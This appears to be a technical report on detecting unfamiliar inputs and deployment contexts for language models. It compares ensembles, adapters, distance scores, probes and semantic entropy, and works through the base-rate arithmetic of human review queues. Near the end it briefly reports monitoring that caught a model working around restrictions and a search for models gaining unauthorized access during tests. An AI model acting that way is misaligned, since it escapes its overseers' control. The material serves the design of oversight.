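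As models get larger, more of the remaining disagreement between ensemble members falls on tokens that are hard to predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by another model's entropy and found that disagreement fell faster with model size on the easier tokens. This could be a problem for an alarm based on disagreement, because the opening words of a routine but open-ended reply are also hard to predict. A large model's remaining disagreement may therefore partly reflect an open-ended reply rather than an unfamiliar input.

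### Why might a larger network hide its own uncertainty?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers one explanation for the decline. If each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble that averages the predictions of M networks, the variance between members is 1/M of the variance between single networks. As M grows, the disagreement between members vanishes, although the individual networks inside them still disagree. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal sub-networks in a similar way.

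Kirsch divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly declined. Kirsch considers the decline modest but large enough to erase a leading detector's advantage over a simple baseline.

In ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images but slightly improved the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing. Less disagreement need not worsen detection, because the AUROC depends only on how inputs rank. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath had earlier found that detection became significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the outcome varies with the task.

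Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by learning masks that select ten different parts of one wide network. These parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks did, which is consistent with internal averaging but does not prove it. When Kirsch scored inputs by entropy, the ten parts together were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network alone. Kirsch did not test the method on language models.

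Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, studied how uncertainty changes with the amount of training data. In image networks, it usually followed a power law on both ordinary and distorted photographs. They found a similar pattern in a GPT-2 model trained with dropout to add numbers modulo 97, though it became clear only after very long training. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave meaningful epistemic uncertainty.

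But the exponents varied unpredictably with the training setup. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, disagreement rose with more data. With dropout, disagreement fell with model size in image Transformers but stayed roughly flat in another type of image network. A developer therefore can't use an exponent from one training recipe to set the threshold for a model trained with another. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that these laws describe only the visible part of the uncertainty.

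### Does disagreement rise in the right places?

In the most encouraging result for detection, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that independently trained models disagreed more on text in specialized notations than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much. They tested 32 passages each of folk tunes, chemical formulas written as strings, chess games and mathematical proofs in the language Lean. The difference persisted in larger models, although disagreement fell with model size in these domains too.

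How well a detector would work depends on the spread of the disagreement scores as well as their averages. Suppose disagreement on unfamiliar passages averages twice its value on familiar ones, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation in each set equals the familiar average, the AUROC is about 0.76. If it is a quarter of that average, the AUROC is nearly 1. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report averages for each domain but no AUROC.

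Dividing disagreement by the number of bytes may also exaggerate the difference, because a tokenizer built mainly for prose tends to cut a chemical string into short pieces, so more predictions contribute to each byte. The four notations differ plainly in style from web prose, and the models may have seen some of them in training, so the result provides little evidence about near-OOD inputs such as an ordinary email in a new workflow.

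A second test asked whether disagreement could predict how wrong a model was at a given point in a text. The researchers used a stronger model's prediction as a stand-in for the true next-token probabilities and measured each smaller model's divergence from it. They compared three predictors of this divergence: the ensemble's disagreement, the entropy of one member, and a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to one member's internal activations). The table gives R², the share of the variation in divergence that each predictor explained, for the largest models tested in each family on 1,280 points in held-out text. A negative value means the predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

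| Model family | Disagreement | Entropy of one model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Disagreement was the best predictor in all four public families, which supports using it as a sign that a better model would answer differently. Its advantage appeared at the larger sizes. However, entropy was the better predictor at every size in the small models that read text one byte at a time.

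Several features of the comparison favor disagreement. Disagreement used two or three models, while entropy used one. The probe had only 1,152 examples to learn from, plus 384 for choosing its settings. For Qwen and Delphi, the stronger model also came from the same family as the models under test, so mistakes shared by the whole family would not count as errors. The test used only ordinary web text, so it measured errors on individual tokens, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

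### The price of a shared history

Branching late saves training compute but removes much of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with byte-level models of up to 170 million parameters. They trained a parent model, returned to one of its earlier checkpoints, and trained a second model from there on the same remaining text in a different order. If the two models share the first b units of a training run of length T, the fraction of disagreement lost, relative to two independent runs, is approximately

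0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

The table combines this law with the cost formula given earlier.

| Share of training in common | Cost of two members (runs) | Cost of five members (runs) | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.6 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 82% |

Sharing the first tenth of training between two models saves only 5% of their combined compute but removes almost a third of their disagreement. This fits the earlier finding that networks reach different solutions mainly because they start from different random weights. By the time the models branch, the shared checkpoint has already fixed much of what would have made them differ.

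The 90% row is an extrapolation, since the latest branch in the experiment came after 62.5% of training. The law must also fail for two models that share all their training, because it predicts that 14% of the disagreement would remain even though the models would be identical. The experiment used only one parent for each model size. At the latest branch, the largest model kept 38% of its disagreement and the smaller ones kept 25% to 32%, so the penalty may be milder in larger models.

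The researchers also tried to restore disagreement by rewarding the branch for differing from its parent. This raised disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it made the members' individual predictions worse. The extra error cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra disagreement, so the ensemble barely improved, and in one case got slightly worse. An operator would see more disagreement, mostly because the reward had made the members' predictions worse.

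### LoRA ensembles

LoRA ensembles are the affordable option for a frontier developer, but their members have the most in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the parent models at the latest branch point and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text. These pairs disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as independent runs did. Full branches from the same checkpoint disagreed two to four times as much as the adapter pairs. Raising the adapters' rank increased disagreement in the larger models but not in the smallest.

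Low rank may not be the only cause of the adapters' lower disagreement, because they also used a different optimizer setup from the full branches, and the researchers tuned its learning rate only at the smallest size. A pool of two adapters still predicted text less well than one model that had continued training with all its weights, so the lower disagreement did not mean there was less reason for uncertainty.

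Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), by contrast, report good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the two results use different baselines. Mühlematter and colleagues compared adapters with models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with models that were pretrained separately. LoRA may lose little diversity compared with full fine-tuning, and both may still miss most of the variety that separate pretraining would provide. Uncertainty about the fine-tuning task may be enough for the operator of a classifier with one narrow job, but gaps in pretraining also matter for a general assistant in a new context.

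An adapter's uncertainty should shrink with more fine-tuning data if it measures how much the model has learned from them. Rosso and colleagues tested this on Phi-2, a pretrained language model, with a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution over the adapter's weights around their trained values. When they fine-tuned the model on subsets of two datasets, one about duplicate questions and one of science questions, the uncertainty stayed flat regardless of subset size. They attribute this to the pretraining data being far larger than the fine-tuning data. A flat score might still rank individual inputs usefully, but it doesn't appear to track how much the model has learned about its task.

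*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether disagreement in LoRA ensembles identifies wrong answers, with poor results. The researchers trained five adapters with different random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Each adapter produced one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers then grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups, so the score is zero if all five answers mean the same thing. The table gives the score's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

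| Dataset | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.598 | 0.500 |

Three of the four results are at chance. On TriviaQA, giving one model five paraphrases of the question scored 0.705 for Llama and 0.761 for Gemma, so the errors were detectable. Adapters on the same frozen model likely repeat the same wrong fact, which would explain the chance results. The scoring may also have discarded information, because it counts two adapters as fully agreeing if they choose the same answer, even when one gives it a probability of 95% and the other 55%. Mutual information would reflect that difference.

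Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3, which is a crude test for mathematics, where a single digit can make an answer wrong. They also tested errors on the kind of question the adapters had trained on, not on unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs is the CodeLlama experiment described earlier, in which five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights did worse than a single model on one task and only slightly better on the other.

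### Bayesian adapters

A Bayesian adapter learns a distribution over adapter weights in one training run, so the developer does not have to train several adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats both thin matrices in a LoRA correction as random. A much smaller random matrix controls each of them, and training adjusts the smaller matrix's distribution to fit the data while a KL penalty keeps it close to a prior. Each draw gives a different adapter, and the variation among their predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the distributions shrink to single points, the method becomes an ordinary deterministic LoRA update.

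The method takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA and adds roughly 420,000 parameters. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report calibration errors up to 84% lower, with competitive accuracy on both familiar and OOD data. These results help a user judge how far to trust an answer, but they do not measure how well the method detects OOD inputs.

As with dropout in adapters, the variation between draws cannot show what pretraining left out, even with better inference over the adapter's weights. The operator also has to run the model once for each draw, so scoring takes about as much compute as with an ensemble of the same size.

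### One larger model or several smaller ones?

Independent runs preserve the most disagreement, but their developer could have spent the same money on one better model. Abe and colleagues found that a larger network could match an ensemble's benefits on images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues work out when this should stop being true for language models. An ensemble predicts text better than the larger model if its disagreement exceeds the drop in loss from using the larger model:

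L̄ − L_pool > L̄ − L_large.

The same amount of training compute can produce either S models of N parameters each or one model with √S times as many parameters, trained on √S times as much text. As models grow, the benefit of enlarging them further falls faster than the disagreement between ensemble members. If the fitted laws continue to hold, the ensemble must therefore outperform the single larger model once N is large enough.

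Their estimates of that point vary widely. For pairs of DataDecide models with matched compute, the estimates range from 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per member. For Pythia pairs, compared with a model twice as large trained on the same text, they range from 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion. Most of the ensembles they tested on ordinary text still did worse than the larger model. In one comparison, two 371-million-parameter DataDecide models had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, the same as a single 598-million-parameter model with nearly the same training compute. On the specialized notations, many of the ensembles already did better than the larger model.

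If frontier models are near the crossover, a developer could train independent members without losing quality relative to a single larger model trained with the same total compute. Running the members would still take more computation. A pair takes 2N parameters' worth per token, against about 1.41N for the single larger model, and five members take 5N against 2.24N.

### Where resampling could still help

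The independent runs within each ensemble used the same training text, so these experiments tested deep ensembles, not bootstrapped ones. In the byte-level models, changing the order of the text as well as the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4% on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test resampling, which changes the text each model is trained on.

Resampling would mainly affect knowledge that depends on very few documents. If k of the N documents in a corpus cover a subject, the chance that a resample omits all of them is (1 − k/N)^N, or about e^−k when N is large. This is 37% for one document, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. Bootstrapped language models might therefore disagree about a fact that appears on only one or two pages, which would warn an operator that there was little evidence for it. Copies of a page elsewhere in the corpus would weaken the effect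 unless the developer resampled them together. Resampling does not help with a subject that no document covers.

A frontier developer is unlikely to accept a full bootstrap, because each run would train on fewer distinct documents. A developer with more text than one run can use could instead give each run a different sample of it. Branches that split off late in training could each continue on their own sample of the remaining text.

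Resampling adds the least compute, almost none, when it is applied to the fine-tuning set of a LoRA ensemble. Suppose two of 10,000 fine-tuning examples show an assistant how to use a certain tool. Each resample has a 13.5% chance of omitting both, so an ensemble of five adapters has about a 52% chance of including at least one trained on neither example. That adapter might disagree with the others when a customer connects the tool, unless the base model already learned to use it in pretraining.

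## Do signals from a single model detect unfamiliar inputs as well?

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to run as one model, so it is worth using only if it detects unfamiliar inputs better than any signal an operator could compute from a single model. The best single-model detectors compare the model's internal representation of an input with its representations of familiar data. They have reached AUROCs above 0.9 on several text benchmarks with hardly any extra computation. Few studies have compared these detectors with an ensemble's disagreement on the same inputs, so most evidence about which is better is indirect.

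### The probability of the text

The simplest signals use probabilities that the model already computes. For a prompt x and a reply of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the perplexity of the reply is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})).

Perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 1.11 if it gave every token 0.9. Output entropy is similar but uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the chosen ones.

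In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity detects unfamiliar inputs poorly. They fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other publishers. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance. The model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, so a failed summary can have low perplexity. Malinin and Gales found the same problem with translation systems that copied their input.

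An operator can also compute the likelihood of the prompt itself, but this depends on how predictable the text is as well as how familiar it is. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* corrects for predictability by comparing the prompt's likelihood under the fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original pretrained model. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −3.0 under the fine-tuned model and −3.8 under the original, the text is hard to predict, but fine-tuning made it much easier, which suggests that it resembles the fine-tuning data. If the average is −3.0 under both models, fine-tuning did not help, and the text is probably unfamiliar. The method needs two models, but the developer already has both.

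### Distance from familiar examples

As a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Averaging the vectors from one layer gives a single vector z for the whole text. A Mahalanobis detector calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over a set of familiar texts, and scores a new text by

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar texts vary little. Suppose the vectors have two independent coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

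A nearest-neighbour detector instead uses the distance from z to the k-th closest familiar text, ‖z − z_(k)‖. It does not assume that familiar texts form a single cluster, but it has to store their vectors. Both detectors measure unfamiliarity directly, so they avoid Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about a label is not the same as unfamiliarity.

Ren and colleagues also tested a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text. A text that is unusual by any standard therefore scores lower than one that is unusual only for the task. The table gives the AUROC for their BBC summarizer, using scores computed from the model's output. The first two columns cover near-OOD inputs and the last two cover far-OOD inputs.

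| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity averaged over ten dropout passes | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

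Monte Carlo dropout beat a single pass in every column but took ten times as much computation. It did worse than the Mahalanobis detectors, especially on news. However, the dropout score was an average perplexity, so the table does not show how well disagreement between the passes would have done.

Detection also depends on whether the Mahalanobis distance is computed from the model's input or its output. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the distance had an AUROC of 0.944 when computed from the summary and only 0.651 when computed from the article. For translation, the input usually worked better.

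Distance failed on one translation dataset, a collection of legal texts, where relative distance computed from the input scored 0.389. These texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. The system also translated them better than any other set, so failing to flag them would have done little harm.

### From LLaMA to newer models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested distance-based detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The best detector overall was cosine distance, a nearest-neighbour method that compares only the directions of vectors. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the familiar data, it detected texts from other datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.99, without any fine-tuning of the models for the task.

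For a near-OOD test, they took customer requests about banking or travel, treated half of the request types as familiar and tried to detect the other half. For example, a request to transfer money might be familiar, while a question about an account balance would be OOD. The table gives the AUROC of cosine distance and the share of OOD requests that the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

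| LLaMA size | Banking, AUROC | Banking, OOD accepted | Travel, AUROC | Travel, OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.891 | 59% | 0.887 | 74% |
| 13 billion | 0.903 | 51% | 0.922 | 73% |
| 30 billion | 0.910 | 42% | 0.928 | 52% |
| 65 billion | 0.956 | 20% | 0.976 | 8% |

The model's highest class probability did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.82. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar requests closed most of this gap. The AUROC for cosine distance rose to 0.964 for banking and 0.978 for travel, and that for class probability rose to 0.936 and 0.942. After fine-tuning on only one example per class, cosine distance still scored at least 0.905 on all four familiar datasets, while the Mahalanobis detector was at chance because it could not estimate a covariance.

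More recent models give similar results. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used a Mahalanobis detector on Qwen3 models without fine-tuning or class labels. On CLINC150, the source of the banking and travel requests, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with 600 million parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. With film reviews as the familiar data, it was 0.951 for the largest model. A more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the representations, scored almost the same at that size (0.900 and 0.949), so using a larger language model helped more than using a more elaborate detector.

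These scores are available as soon as the model has read the prompt, whereas perplexity can't be computed until the model has written a reply. Even the elaborate detector added only 5.4 milliseconds.

However, the test inputs were short, and a deployed agent may receive a prompt of 50,000 tokens. If 60 of those tokens describe a new payment tool, they contribute about 0.1% of the average vector. The operator would probably have to score the tool description separately to detect that it is unfamiliar.

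### When distance ranks inputs backwards

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, shows that a high AUROC can come from differences in text length. One distance-based score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919 on a small Qwen3 model, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. An operator could likewise mistake sensitivity to length for detection of unfamiliar inputs if the unfamiliar prompts in a test happen to be longer than the familiar ones.

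Even when texts are matched for length, distance can rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the reference data. Saghir used nine numbers to summarize how each text's representation changes from layer to layer, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from non-hateful posts. Hateful posts scored lower than non-hateful ones more often than not (AUROC 0.444). Their center was farther away, but they were less spread out, and a tighter spread can outweigh a farther center. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its center plus its spread. With nine features, familiar texts average about 9, nearly all from spread. A group whose center contributes 1 and whose spread contributes 5 averages only 6, so it looks more typical than the familiar texts.

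The reversal also occurred with toxic comments and ironic tweets, but not with spam or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A narrow new use, in which thousands of requests follow one template, might form a similarly tight cluster. An operator could detect this by comparing the spread of a deployment's scores with the spread of scores for familiar inputs, in addition to checking individual requests.

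Choosing a different internal representation can help too. In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on medical exam questions. In each adapted layer, the matrix A compresses the layer's input to 16 numbers. They averaged these numbers over the tokens, joined them across layers and used the result in place of the last layer's representation. The table gives the AUROC for detecting questions on other subjects.

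| Subject | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge (near) | 0.651 | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy (near) | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| College biology (near) | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Computer science (far) | 0.587 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Professional law (far) | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The adapter made a large difference on the near-OOD subjects. Salimbeni and colleagues propose it as a runtime monitor of whether a model "is being used for the intended task", which is close to what the operator wants to know. But it requires a fairly narrow fine-tuning task, and providers must keep the adapter separate rather than merge it into the main weights, as they usually do to save time. Customers also can't compute any of these distances unless the provider shares internal representations. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language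 Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids such signals for this reason.

### Probes trained on activations

A probe learns what to look for from labelled examples. Its input is the same vector z, and the usual form computes

1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

as the probability that the input is unfamiliar, with w and b chosen to separate the examples. When Ren and colleagues trained a probe to tell BBC summaries from summaries of web text, it detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.989, better than any distance. But it gave near-OOD and far-OOD inputs largely overlapping scores, so an operator could not use it to put the strangest cases first.

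Probes are limited because someone has to supply the unfamiliar examples they are trained on. Saghir's probe, trained on labelled toxic and hateful texts, reached 0.644 on new hateful posts, where distance had ranked the posts backwards. On toxic comments from a different source it reached only 0.555, and the confidence interval included chance. A probe trained on past unfamiliar uses may therefore miss new ones.

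### Repeated sampling scored by meaning

An operator can also ask one model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning, usually by checking whether each of two replies implies the other, and computes

−Σ P(C) log₂ P(C)

over the groups C, where P(C) is the share of probability in each group. "10 cents" and "$0.10" fall into the same group. If ten equally weighted replies split six, three and one, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. The original method weights replies by their probabilities, but simple counts also work when an operator can see only the text.

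The method resembles an ensemble, except that all the replies come from the same weights. Their variety therefore reflects the model's next-token probabilities, not how those probabilities would change across training runs.

Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, using factual questions, school mathematics and programming problems. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, belong to this family. They measure how similar each pair of replies is instead of sorting replies into fixed groups. Deg is roughly the average dissimilarity, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings. The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Larger models also had lower uncertainty scores, so an operator would have to set a new threshold after an upgrade, as with ensembles.

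Sampling misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small Qwen2.5 model answering a mathematics question. Its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, although its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. They argue that each step from internal state to token probabilities to meaning discards information. Discarding some of it helped with an opinion question, because the replies expressed one view in many different phrasings.

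Semantic entropy is poorly suited to finding unfamiliar contexts. Ten suggested names for a cat could have ten different meanings and so get the maximum score of 3.3 bits, although the request is routine. The supplier's email from the earlier payment example might produce ten replies that all agree to pay.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Ou and colleagues tested only whether uncertainty identifies wrong answers, and Liang and colleagues observe that most research on language models does the same. A method that identifies wrong answers well may not detect unfamiliar inputs well, and vice versa.

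Salimbeni and colleagues found that, on the same model, the adapter distance detected near-OOD questions with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.89, but distinguished wrong answers from right ones on those questions with an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance. Output entropy scored 0.541 on the second task, and adding the two signals together gave 0.576. The last three AUROCs are too low to be much use for catching errors.

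Ren and colleagues found that the two kinds of score complement each other when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. They asked people to rate the summaries and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Score | BBC articles only | Four sources mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
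| Sum of their percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among familiar articles, distance gave almost no information about summary quality. When the inputs also included Reddit stories, chat conversations and other news, distance was more useful than perplexity, mostly because the model summarized unfamiliar sources badly. The combined score did well in both cases. An operator can compute it without labels by ranking each new input against earlier ones on both scores and adding the ranks.

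Methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can sometimes also detect wrong answers. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each next-token prediction as a classification and apply OOD scores to it. They report strong accuracy at detecting wrong answers in reasoning tasks from a single reply.

### What an ensemble adds

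Ensembles have mostly outperformed a single model's confidence, which is a weak baseline for detecting unfamiliar text. Disagreement outperformed entropy in Malinin and Gales's translation systems. In the public model families tested by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, it predicted errors better than both entropy and a linear probe with few training examples. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single model at far-OOD detection but had no such advantage at withholding unreliable answers. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on the records of intensive-care patients and tested them on newborns. Their mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the highest class probability.

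Disagreement looks weaker when compared with distance. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), the mutual information of a Bayesian adapter trained to judge the sentiment of short texts detected news articles with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. Liu, Zhan and colleagues got 0.99 with cosine distance for a similar contrast between film reviews and other text. The models and datasets differed, but news and film reviews are so unlike each other that 0.8 is a modest result. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), the epistemic part of a Bayesian adapter's uncertainty, which measures disagreement, separated unfamiliar sentences from familiar ones less well than the aleatoric part did.

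Disagreement could detect unfamiliar inputs less well than distance does and still be a good measure of what a model does not know. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, point out that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty need not detect OOD inputs well, and that good detection does not show the estimate to be correct. They therefore compared 17 uncertainty methods with known uncertainty, using tables of real measurements with simulated outcomes. Most methods tracked the spread of the plausible functions more closely than the expected error of the prediction because they missed the predictor's bias, so a prediction can have a systematic error and still get a low uncertainty score.

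An ensemble could still be worth having if it detects inputs that a distance score misses. The most useful experiment for an operator would add the disagreement among several independently trained language models to a Mahalanobis score and measure how much detection of near-OOD prompts improves. No such result appears to have been published as of December 2026.

### Checking the deployment instead of the text

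All of these detectors, including ensembles, depend on text that the model reads or writes. In the payment example, the change was in what the model could do with an ordinary email. The provider can often see that change directly, because a customer who connects a model to a payment system usually has to send the provider a description of the tool.

A direct comparison would work as follows:

1. The developer records each tested use as an entry that lists the task, the users, the tools and what happens to the output.
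2. When a customer sets up a deployment, a program reads the tools and instructions from its configuration and asks the customer for anything missing.
3. The program flags the deployment if no entry covers it.

If the developer tested the model with a tool that saves draft emails, and the customer adds one that pays invoices, the program flags the deployment before the first email arrives. The check takes almost no computation and is needed only when the configuration changes. The reviewer also sees that the untested tool caused the flag, whereas a high disagreement score comes with no explanation.

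The comparison fails when the configuration does not show the change. The hospital from the earlier example might write its own software to turn the model's replies into orders, and the provider would still see a reference tool that answers questions about doses. A tool that runs arbitrary code has the same description whether the model uses it to draw charts or to move money. Customers may also describe their use inaccurately, or change it later without changing the instructions.

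The list is hard to write at the right level of detail. Twenty tools can form about a million different combinations, so requiring an exact match would flag nearly every deployment. Checking each tool separately would pass a deployment that combines a tool for reading customer records with one for sending email, even if the developer had never tested the two together. Someone has to decide which combinations matter. There appear to be no published measurements of how accurately such a check identifies untested uses.

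Written instructions are harder to compare than lists of tools. One option is to compute the distance between a customer's instructions and those of the tested uses, which would keep a few new sentences from being overlooked in a long prompt. But that distance could barely change after a small but important edit, such as deleting a line that requires the model to wait for a person's approval.

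## What happens when the score decides which cases a person reviews?

Most requests to a language model are ordinary, so even an accurate detector can fill the review queue with false alarms.

### One request in a thousand

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests a day and that 1,000 of them come from unfamiliar deployment contexts. Its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar requests and has a false positive rate of 5%. The number of flags per day is

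0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 950 + 49,950 = 50,900,

and only 1.9% of them are right. At three minutes each, reading them would occupy about 318 people for eight hours a day.

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. Here that is 1 to 999 multiplied by 19, or about 1 to 53. For half the flags to be right, the detection rate would have to be 999 times the false positive rate.

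A higher threshold shortens the queue but misses more unfamiliar requests. To see how many, assume that familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow bell curves of the same width, with centers d standard deviations apart. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z for the point that only a fraction f of the curve exceeds. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and the detection rate at a false positive rate of f is Φ(d − z).

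Under this assumption, the detector above has an AUROC of 0.99. The table compares it with a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, close to what Barkley and colleagues measured with a Qwen3 model on customer requests.

| False positive rate | False flags per day | Caught, AUROC 0.99 | Share of flags that are right | Caught, AUROC 0.90 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 950 | 1.9% | 567 | 1.1% |
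| 1% | 9,990 | 832 | 7.7% | 304 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 579 | 37% | 101 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 334 | 77% | 28 | 22% |

With an AUROC of 0.90, cutting the queue to about 1,100 requests a day means missing nine in ten unfamiliar requests. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and the lower rows depend on the extreme tails, where the approximation is least reliable.

An automated second stage can shorten the queue further. If a second detector has the same 95% and 5% rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 3,400 of the 50,900 flags remain, and 27% of those are correct. The gain is smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes, as two scores computed from the same model might. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filters its own monitoring in stages. About 50 cases a week reach human reviewers after the automated filtering, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's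 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At 50,900 flags a day, the weekly queue would be about 7,000 times as long.

The events that matter can also be much rarer than one in a thousand. In an assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a monitor that caught every case but had a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about ten or more false alarms for each true one.

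A 2026 search by Anthropic had an even lower base rate. The company was looking for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. That is one for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed, so people could not have done that review by hand.

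### Flagging a whole deployment

A customer's deployment usually sends many requests, so an operator could average their scores and flag the deployment instead of the request. This seems to rescue even a weak detector. Take one with an AUROC of 0.70, which under the same bell-curve assumption means d = 0.74, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means z = 3.09. The chance of catching a single unfamiliar request is

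Φ(0.74 − 3.09) = Φ(−2.35), or about 1%.

Averaging n independent scores leaves the centers of the two bell curves where they were but divides each standard deviation by √n. The detection rate becomes Φ(d√n − z). For 50 requests, this is

Φ(0.74 × 7.07 − 3.09) = Φ(2.15), or about 98%.

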